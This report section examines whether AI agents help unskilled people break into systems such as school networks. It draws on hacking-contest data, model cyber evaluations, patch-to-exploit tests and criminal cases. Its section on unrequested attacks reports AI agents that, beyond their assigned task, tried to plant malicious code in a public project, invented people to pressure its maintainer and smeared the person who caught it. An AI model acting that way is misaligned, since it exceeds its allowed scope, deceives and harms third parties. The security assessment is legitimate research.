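Hacking competitions involve far more people, but the players choose whether to use AI. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a three-day contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. On the very easy challenges, the solve rate was 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams.

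Two press articles drew opposite lessons about beginners from this contest. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage from AI was largest among lower-ranked teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

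Both reports can be right, because a team can solve more challenges and still take longer over them. For a pupil trying to get into a school's records, finishing matters more than speed, so the first finding is more relevant. Neither report is really about beginners, though. Hack The Box grouped the teams by final rank rather than experience, so a low-ranked team might have been experts with only one free evening. The group it labels "early career" is all the teams together.

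The figure of 3.2 can also mislead, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human teams solved. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge (a ratio of 1.5), and 10% and 1% solve another (a ratio of 10). The average ratio is 5.75, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 1.7 times the human teams' rate. In NeuroGrid, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, which is also a ratio of about 1.7. I would use 1.7 rather than 3.2 for the size of the advantage.

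Even the figure of 1.7 doesn't measure uplift in the sense used here, because people who had an agent ready for a contest in late 2025 were probably keener, and perhaps more skilled, than those who didn't. Hack The Box didn't assign teams to use AI at random, though it calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later Hack The Box brief about a 2026 contest, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents, and warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. The same warning applies to NeuroGrid. Hack The Box sells training, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that AI works best for trained people.

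The competition data most relevant to the original worry about a teenager come from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyses six years of its records. The 2026 contest had 14,286 participants, including 4,338 middle or high school pupils. Half of the US school teams solved at least one hard challenge that year, up from roughly one in five in 2025. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved a hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

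Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely explanation, although they did not measure who used it. They also considered leaked answers, easier challenges and stronger entrants. Leaks are unlikely because they usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, and in 2026 players solved new challenges within minutes of the opening. The case against easier challenges is weaker because it depends on the organisers' own judgement that the difficulty had stayed the same.

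To rule out stronger entrants as an explanation, Kearns and colleagues point to people who returned for a second competition. Before AI tools were common, 84% of them improved their ranking relative to the field, but only 41% did so after 2023. They acknowledge that part of that fall would happen anyway if the rest of the field had improved, and that the later group may have been less specialised. Even so, the share of school teams that solved a hard challenge rose by about 30 percentage points in one year, and it is hard to think of anything other than AI that could have changed so much so quickly. The figure includes both pupils who used AI and pupils who didn't, so it doesn't measure how much the users gained.

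At Insomni'hack, another contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges, according to Macaulay and colleagues. One of the three that AI couldn't solve required tricking the organisers in person.

Some picoCTF players let agents work without checking the results. The agents found websites that claimed to list the answers, copied false answers from them and submitted those. Several players then complained that they had not meant to cheat and shouldn't be disqualified, and others asked the university to get the websites taken down. Kearns and colleagues treat these reports as preliminary, but the reports suggest that a beginner can run an agent without knowing what it has accessed or done. In an attack on a real school, the agent could do things the beginner never intended.

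## How far models get without a skilled operator

No trial has yet given beginners a 2026 agent, so the best evidence on the newest models comes from tests in which the model works with little or no expert help. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that engineers at the company "with no formal security training" had asked the model to look overnight for remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. They reported that the engineers had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

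If the claim is accurate, the person giving the instruction no longer needs to know how to write an exploit. It is much weaker evidence about what a teenager could do, because engineers at an AI company can program, probably use agents every day, and work alongside people who have built software for this job. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how often they woke up without a working exploit, or which software they attacked. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

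Another result from the same announcement is better evidence because it can be compared with an older model's result. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of certain machines. It did this without human help after the first request. An outside research firm had already shown that Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

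The model scanned the core of Linux, another operating system, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the system's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did better at writing exploits that give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. It picked 40 flaws that looked usable from a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits of this kind for more than half of those 40.

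Searching for new flaws is expensive. A thousand runs on one operating system cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so a beginner with $50 to spend would probably not have found it.

### A simulated attack of 32 steps

An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. To test longer sequences of steps, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called "The Last Ones". It imitates a company's network divided into several segments. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a person 20 hours, while its technical paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack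 Scenarios*, gives 14 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An earlier article in The Decoder gave 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

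Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the April version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Two equally good versions would differ by at least as much as these did about 37% of the time. The newer version is still probably better, because it also solved the range that the April version failed to solve.

Models got further when AISI let them run for longer, which took no extra skill from the operator. In the technical paper's tests of earlier models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A beginner can therefore make up for some lack of skill by paying for a longer run.

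A run does not cost very much. Opus 4.6's best run at the higher limit took about ten hours and cost about $80, according to figures from the technical paper that Bowley cites in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost about $400.

The range was easier to attack than most real networks. AISI started each model inside the network, so the test doesn't show whether a model could have broken in. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. The designers had also built in a chain of flaws, so there was always a way through. Specialists started the runs, as they did in RAND's retest with Claude Code.

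AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Many school districts' networks are probably also small and weakly defended. A pupil already has an account and may be able to connect a laptop to the school's network, which could provide some of the access needed. But logging in to a web page that shows grades gives much less access than a foothold among the district's servers.

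### Longer tasks

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. This is roughly how much skilled work a beginner can hand over before the agent is likely to need help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

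The trend up to February is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI's analysis of METR's data on software tasks gives a similar 4.2 months. The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so harder tasks would be needed to measure the limit of its abilities.

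These tasks are also self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills an attack needs, so an agent that can work unaided for twice as long won't necessarily break into twice as many targets.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this rating. Experts watched the model work but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, and it could run up to 64 subagents.

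In one test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox, which is meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find and exploit flaws in an operating system hardened against attack. According to OpenAI, that exploit turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

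This comes closer to testing an unskilled operator than the Anthropic engineers' story does, because OpenAI deliberately kept expertise out of the instructions. But it was an expert who noticed that the first browser was the wrong version. A beginner might have thought he had succeeded until the exploit failed on a real computer, though he could then have told the agent and asked it to try again. OpenAI gives details of only these two successes and doesn't report how many targets Astra failed to break into or what the runs cost. With 64 agents working for up to 41 hours, the runs may have cost far more than a teenager could afford.

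Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI thinks memorised knowledge may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it remembered. This makes the test a poor measure of reasoning, but the remembered flaw would work just as well for a beginner whose target had installed neither patch. On a newer set of flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended, it still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

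Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 59% in simulated attacks with several stages, up from 27%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. These failures seem to conflict with OpenAI's own results, but Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets and given the model different amounts of time.

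Astra was hardly any better at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A beginner with the newer model might therefore get further into a network but be no less likely to be caught. The posts AISI had listed by October 26, 2026, include no Astra result for the 32-step range.

### From patch to exploit

For schools that are slow to install updates, how quickly attackers can exploit known flaws may matter more than whether they find new ones. When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". An attacker still has to turn that information into a working exploit, which used to take skilled people days or weeks.

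In June 2026, Anthropic published tests of how quickly Mythos Preview could exploit newly disclosed flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, the company chose Microsoft Windows and Firefox flaws that became public in January and February, after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. The model produced its first Windows exploit, a basic one, in 31 minutes. It could crash the system with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and built eight full exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. From 18 Firefox patches, it built another eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. The Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in all, or roughly $2,000 each.

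These results mean a district has less time to install a patch. A district that takes 30 days is exposed for nine days if attackers need 21 days to write an exploit, and for 29 days if they need only one day. Small IT teams often can't go much faster, because they have to test patches first and take systems offline to install some of them. Districts that are years behind were already in danger from exploits anyone could download, so AI adds less risk for them. The risk grows most for districts a few weeks behind, which used to be reasonably safe from amateurs.

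The Windows exploits give more control to someone who already has access to the machine, and a Firefox exploit works only if somebody opens a malicious page, so an attacker would need other steps as well. Anthropic's security researchers ran the tests. $2,000 is a lot for a school pupil, but only one person has to pay it, because a beginner can use an exploit that somebody else has made and shared.

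### The dispute over Mythos

Many security professionals thought the reaction to Mythos was excessive. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Insurance Journal's reprint of the Reuters article, includes the views of two experts. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, accepted that the model was a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most threats still didn't rely on AI.

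In May, Anthony Grieco of the network equipment maker Cisco said users needed a good harness and enough computing power to get the most out of Mythos. He compared a newcomer to someone who has only ridden a bicycle trying to drive a Formula One car. The harness now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did then. Astra broke into the browser with OpenAI's standard harness, and RAND's researchers used an ordinary copy of Claude Code. The cost of computing is still a barrier for hard targets.

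In the same article, the researcher who said AI had been finding too many bugs for months also said that Mythos could find more of them "with a weaker prompt" than earlier models. This supports the worry about beginners, who would benefit more than skilled people because skilled people could already write the detailed instructions that earlier models needed.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had published the model's successes without its rate of false alarms. Anthropic's reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but those reports had already been filtered. If the raw output contains thousands of mistakes, someone skilled has to sort through it. Other researchers have found that models that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing but false ones in correct code.

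False alarms are a bigger problem for a defender, who has to check every report, than for an attacker, who can let the agent test each flaw by trying to exploit it. Confirming that an exploit works on a practice copy takes little expert judgement. Irregular's test of Astra partly addresses the complaint because it reports failures as well as successes, but it omits the rate of false alarms. Each false alarm costs the attacker money, or draws attention if he tests it on the real target.

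Schneier and Lie also expect models to do worst on unusual software, because it differs from what they trained on. That could protect some school systems, although in OpenAI's tests Astra fully solved 99.2% of exercises in analysing privately written programs when given four tries, and it couldn't have seen those programs in training. If a student information system runs on an outside company's servers, a pupil has no copy of the program to give to the agent, so the agent would have to probe the live system, where somebody might notice.

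Aisle found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that Aisle's researchers already knew where the flaws were and showed the models only those pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told her that the hard part is finding the weak point among millions of lines. A beginner can't do that alone. Someone could build a program that feeds a small model one piece of code after another, but building that program takes skill.

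Open-weight models have since improved. In July 2026, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that the result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

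Bowley objected in April that a human expert would finish the 32-step range more cheaply and reliably than Mythos Preview. He estimated that the model would cost $880 per run, because he expected the later steps to use more tokens. That looks too high, since both models had the same token limit, which would put a run at about $400. The table shows how the comparison changes with the cost per run and the success rate, assuming that the newer version costs the same to run.

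| Who does the work | Cost per run | Runs finished | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 of 10 | about $2,900 |
| Mythos Preview, May, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 6 of 10 | about $1,500 |
| Mythos Preview, April, five times Opus 4.6's cost | $400 | 3 of 10 | about $1,300 |
| Mythos Preview, May, five times Opus 4.6's cost | $400 | 6 of 10 | about $670 |
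| Human expert, 14 hours | $1,750 to $2,625 | assumed to finish | $1,750 to $2,625 |

By May, the model was cheaper than the expert even on Bowley's estimate of the cost of a run. The comparison also assumes that the attacker can hire the expert. That is easy for a company testing its own network, but a 15-year-old who wants to get into his school's records would have to find and trust a criminal willing to take the job.

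### Attacks the user never asked for

An agent may also attack systems that its user never named. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

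In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A 24-year-old, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the code and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media, and the agent then used a fake account to discredit him. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete without going outside it, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Anthropic has reported four other incidents, in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when the evaluation was mistakenly connected to the internet. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unrequested attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than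 earlier OpenAI models had.

The models in these incidents lacked some of the public versions' safeguards, so the rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. But even with specialists designing the tests, AISI took up to three days to notice what its agents were doing. A teenager who tells an agent to get into one school's system and leaves it running overnight is unlikely to set clear limits or check what else it attacked.

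## Recorded attacks by low-skilled people using AI

Criminal cases and company reports give some idea of who attacks real organisations with AI's help, and how they use it. The best-known cases involve Japanese teenagers who used ChatGPT. Most of them could already program, and at least two had done well in security competitions, though some journalists have presented the cases as proof that a chatbot can turn a child into a hacker.

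### The Bandai Channel attack

On November 4, 2025, someone used a flaw in Bandai Channel, a Japanese anime streaming service run by Bandai Namco Filmworks, to cancel 46,812 users' accounts. Police arrested a 15-year-old high school student on July 4, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese teen arrested for cyberattack that unsubscribed over 46,000 anime accounts*. He was in his last year of junior high school at the time of the attack. He admitted the allegations and said he had nothing against the company.

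Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that the boy found the flaw by analysing the company's data traffic. He had started learning to program in about fourth grade. When the company noticed the damage and blocked him, he continued by changing his IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) about 30 times.

The company went to the police the same month, and investigators identified him from communication records, according to Jiji Press' *４．６万アカウントを退会処理＝「バンダイチャンネル」、無断で*. So changing addresses got him past the company's blocks but did not keep the police from identifying him. The same police unit had already arrested him in June 2026 on suspicion of getting into other people's accounts.

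The attack disrupted the service from November 6 until the company fully restored it in December. NDTV reports that the company announced refunds and asked people whose accounts he had cancelled to register again. The company also said that personal data from up to 1.36 million accounts might have leaked, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. He obtained email addresses and user names, but police have found no misuse of them, according to Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco*.

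News outlets have described ChatGPT's role differently. Automaton's headline refers to "ChatGPT-generated malware". UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, concluded that teenagers were using the chatbot for attacks that once took much more time and skill. Okaz went further and called the case conclusive proof that AI lets a teenage amateur take down the servers of giant companies.

The boy described it differently. "I created the source code for the withdrawal process myself," he said, according to *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, a Hiru News reprint of an article from the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun. His program was slow, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in a different programming language.

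Some of the confusion may come from translation. Jiji's Japanese article says he used ChatGPT but describes the program with a verb that means making something oneself. Its English article says only that he used ChatGPT "to create a malicious program", which a reader could easily take to mean that the model wrote it.

If the boy's account is right, he had already found the flaw and written code to exploit it when ChatGPT helped him make the code faster. He cancelled about 207 accounts a minute for three hours and 46 minutes. Nobody has reported how much faster the new version was, but if the old one ran at a tenth of that speed, it would have cancelled about 4,700 accounts in the same time. It would have needed nearly 38 hours to cancel as many accounts as he did, which would have given the company much longer to stop him. So ChatGPT may have greatly increased the damage even though it did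 not make the break-in possible.

The case is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can supply the skill a beginner lacks. It fits better with Lindner's view that people with some technical background will gain the most.

The boy's statement reached the public through the police and the press, and a 15-year-old might exaggerate his own part. He was speaking only about the code that cancelled accounts, so ChatGPT may have done more on the code that got into them. But according to the police, he found a flaw by studying network traffic, which supports the view that he was not a beginner.

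### Earlier cases in Japan

An attack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, involved far more personal data. Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over the attack in December 2025. He had allegedly taken about 7.25 million sets of membership information with a program he created using ChatGPT, according to Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). The attack forced the company to suspend parts of its app. Investigators had not confirmed any misuse of the data.

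Adnkronos reported that he had also learned to program in elementary school and won an award in a cybersecurity competition. Police believe that ChatGPT helped him write and change the program, and that he hid the purpose of his requests. He announced the attack in advance and described its success live on social media. Even so, police came across him only while investigating another group, and they arrested him more than ten months after the attack.

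In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, aged 18. He had taught himself programming from about third grade and once came third in a cybersecurity competition, according to Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026). He allegedly sent more than 7.24 million fraudulent commands to the app's server over three days in January 2025, or about 28 a second. The number of commands is close to the number of records taken, so each command may have fetched about one member's details.

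The 17-year-old's program had been shared in a social media group chat. The authorities believe that others may have used it in the attack, including a boy who was then in the sixth grade of elementary school. He is closer to the beginner people worried about than either of the arrested teenagers, although nobody has said publicly how skilled he was or what part he played. If he did take part, he needed only the finished program and may never have asked ChatGPT for anything. Models can help people make more of these programs, and refusing to help the youngest users does not stop them from getting one from someone else.

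Three younger teenagers had attacked the phone company Rakuten Mobile before that. In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested boys aged 14, 15 and 16 who had allegedly logged in to the company's system as other people and opened phone lines in those people's names. Police believe they obtained at least 2,500 lines in about six months from December 2023, according to The Japan Times (2025). The boys sold the lines for about ¥7.5 million (some $50,000) in cryptocurrency and spent the money on online casinos and game consoles.

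The boys had bought the login details from someone they met on the messaging app Telegram. Police found about 3.3 billion sets of IDs and passwords on their computers. Rakuten let each customer open up to 15 lines, so about 170 working logins could have been enough to open all 2,500. The hard part was finding working logins among so many and then filling in the forms thousands of times. The boys did both with a program whose development the 16-year-old led.

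Reports again differ on how much ChatGPT helped. VnExpress's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), an AFP story based partly on Japanese media, says the boys developed the program using ChatGPT. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* (2025), which relied on the Yomiuri newspaper, says they made the program themselves and used ChatGPT to improve its speed and efficiency. The second version is more specific and resembles what the Bandai Channel attacker said about his own program. In either version, the boys got in with passwords they had bought, as Lane did at PowerSchool.

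In the Japanese case that best fits the idea of AI replacing missing skill, police arrested a man from Kawasaki in May 2024 for creating ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Japan man arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that he is believed to have combined answers from several AI systems, using his home computer and smartphone, and that this was thought to be the first such case in Japan. He did this in March 2023, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. In October 2024 a court gave him a suspended sentence of three years.

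He told police he had wanted to make money easily. The security company Trend Micro called the case symbolic because he had no work experience in IT (*生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察*, 2024). But employment history is a weak test of skill. The Bandai Channel attacker had never worked for an IT company either. Trend Micro also sells protection against ransomware, so it benefits when people believe anyone can make it.

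Prosecutors charged the man with creating the program. To earn anything from it, he would still have needed to get it onto someone's computer, persuade the victim to pay and collect the money without being identified. The case shows that someone with no IT background could produce malicious code with a 2023 chatbot, but it doesn't show that he could carry out an attack.

### What companies have reported

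AI developers can see some of what users ask their models to do, so they learn of cases that never reach court. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believed the seller seemed unable to write or fix essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. The company banned the seller's account.

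This case fits the concern about non-experts better than any of the teenagers' cases, because the seller apparently lacked a skill that his product required. But Anthropic inferred his ability from his requests, and someone who asks for help with every step may just be lazy or in a hurry. He also knew where to sell ransomware and how to present it, so he probably had some experience with crime. His customers still had to break into their targets' systems themselves.

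The same report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped find ways in, collect login details and choose which data to take. It also read stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

An operation on that scale would previously have needed several people. Anthropic described this criminal as sophisticated, though, so the case mainly shows an agent replacing labour. The agent also helped set the price and write the demands, which many beginners would find difficult. The demands alone are not evidence of how much the victims paid.

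OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose members had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, so the accounts' operator mostly used it to develop and fix separate components. The operator had to know which components an attack needs in order to ask for them, and was therefore probably an experienced criminal using ChatGPT to save time.

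Amazon reported a more worrying case in February 2026. Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking attacker seeking money gained access to more than 600 firewalls, devices that control traffic between a network and the internet, in more than 55 countries. Amazon judged his technical ability to be low to medium. He used several commercial AI services to plan his attacks and write his tools. In some cases he moved from the firewall into the organisation's network and stole login details.

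He got into the firewalls through login pages that their owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. He did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. When he met better defences, he usually moved on to another target. Amazon's researchers discovered the campaign because he had left his plans, tools and details of his victims on a server they could read.

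The case supports the argument that an attacker with little skill can succeed if he doesn't care which target he hits. A school district with a firewall in the same condition could have been one of the 600. But a pupil who wants to change a grade needs to get into one particular district, and cannot move on to another if its password is strong.

Google announced on May 11, 2026, that it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. Google called the case the first of its kind, according to Insurance Journal. Such a group presumably has members who can check a flaw, build the rest of the attack and handle the money, so the case is evidence about skilled users rather than beginners. Beginners could benefit if the group sold or leaked the exploit before the software's maker issued a patch.

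The table compares the cases involving teenagers and individual operators. The descriptions of skill come from police, prosecutors and companies, and in the Bandai Channel case partly from the suspect.

| Case | What the person could already do | What the AI did | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandai Channel | Found the flaw and wrote a slow program | Helped to make the program faster | 46,812 accounts cancelled |
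| Kaikatsu Club | Programmed since childhood, won a security award | Helped to write and change the program | About 7.25 million records taken |
| Rakuten Mobile | Bought logins and developed a program | Improved the program, or helped to write it | At least 2,500 phone lines |
| Kawasaki ransomware | No work experience in IT | Supplied information for the code | No attack charged |
| Ransomware seller | Apparently could not write the essential parts | Wrote and repaired them | Packages sold for $400 to $1,200 |
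| Extortion with Claude Code | Already a sophisticated criminal | Carried out much of the attack | At least 17 organisations |
| Firewalls | Low to medium ability | Planned attacks and wrote tools | More than 600 devices |

The two people who most clearly lacked skill made malicious programs, but neither is known to have broken into a system himself. The firewall attacker, who had a little more skill, broke in only where passwords were weak. None of these cases shows a complete beginner using AI to get through good defences.

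### No documented case against a school

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have documented a case in which a person without hacking skill used AI to break into a school's computer systems. The Japanese teenagers attacked companies, not schools, and most of them could program. Lane's attack on PowerSchool doesn't count because he was an experienced hacker.

Perhaps few pupils have tried to break into school systems with AI. A pupil who can watch a teacher type a password may see no need for a model, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Cases may also have gone unreported. A district may not notice a changed grade, or it may deal with the pupil privately. Even if it calls the police, they may not ask whether he used a chatbot.

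The number of unreported cases could be fairly large. If each such break-in independently had a 5% chance of leading to a public report that mentions AI, the chance of no reports would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, after 20 break-ins and about 5% after 60. The 5% reporting rate is invented, but the example shows why the lack of reports is reasonable evidence against hundreds of cases and only weak evidence against a couple of dozen.

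Cases also take a long time to become public. Police arrested the Bandai Channel suspect eight months after the attack. In the Kaikatsu Club case, the second arrest took nearly 18 months, and in the Kawasaki case, the arrest came almost 14 months after the ransomware was created. All the Japanese offences predate the agents that RAND tested in spring 2026. If a pupil attacked his school with one of those agents in May 2026, the public might not hear of it until 2027.

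### What case records cannot show

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. If someone uses three companies' chatbots, each company may see only fairly ordinary questions and miss the plan that connects them. The Kawasaki man used several services, and so did the attacker Amazon reported. Amazon saw more than any one developer could because the attacker was careless and it found his files.

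Developers also decide which cases to publish, and they have reason to choose striking ones, which make their models look powerful and their security teams look alert. An unskilled person who gave up after an hour is unlikely to appear in a threat report, even if there are thousands of similar cases. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these reports because they don't include the number of people who tried.

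Nobody monitors conversations with an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer, but a developer can learn of such use by accident. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a case involving influence operations rather than hacking. A person with ties to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish progress reports on these operations, and the reports suggested that the campaign also relied on locally deployed AI models. OpenAI could see this only because he had put the reports into ChatGPT.

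Police records have different gaps. They cover only people who got caught, and young offenders who boast may be easier to catch. The Kaikatsu Club suspect announced his attack on social media, and one of the Rakuten boys told investigators that they had boasted online to win respect. Japan may also stand out partly because its police tell reporters when a suspect has used ChatGPT. Police elsewhere could charge the same offence on the same evidence without mentioning AI, because the law on unauthorised access usually doesn't depend on how the offender wrote his program.

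Investigators also cannot observe what an attacker would have done without the model, and a criminal case, unlike a randomised trial, has no comparison group. The attacker's own opinion is weak evidence, since he may blame the chatbot to seem less guilty or play down its role to seem more skilled. The Kawasaki man could perhaps have rented ransomware from another criminal. The Bandai Channel attacker already had slow code of his own, so without ChatGPT he might have cancelled fewer accounts that evening, or spent another week rewriting the program and cancelled just as many.

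## How developers decide that a model helps attackers too much

Developers rely mainly on tests to decide whether to release a model, because arrests and company reports come too late. The largest developers have written capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger protection. Most of these thresholds concern severe attacks or well-defended targets, so a model could help a beginner get into a neglected school network and still fall below them.

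### From threat scenario to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat scenario, which describes who attacks, how, and what harm follows. OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies also tend to start from the worst outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying past disasters such as NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017.

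OpenAI's staff then name the ability that would make the scenario possible and choose tests for it. They use the best harness available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. For automated tests, they decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. They treat the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

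Suppose a small gang wants to shut down hundreds of hospitals but can't break into a reasonably defended network. OpenAI might decide to look more closely at any model that can take over at least half of a set of practice networks. If a new model took over 60% of them, experts would check whether the networks were realistic. They might conclude that the networks were too easy and that the model was still below the threshold.

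The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group advises whether they reduce the risk enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, but the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

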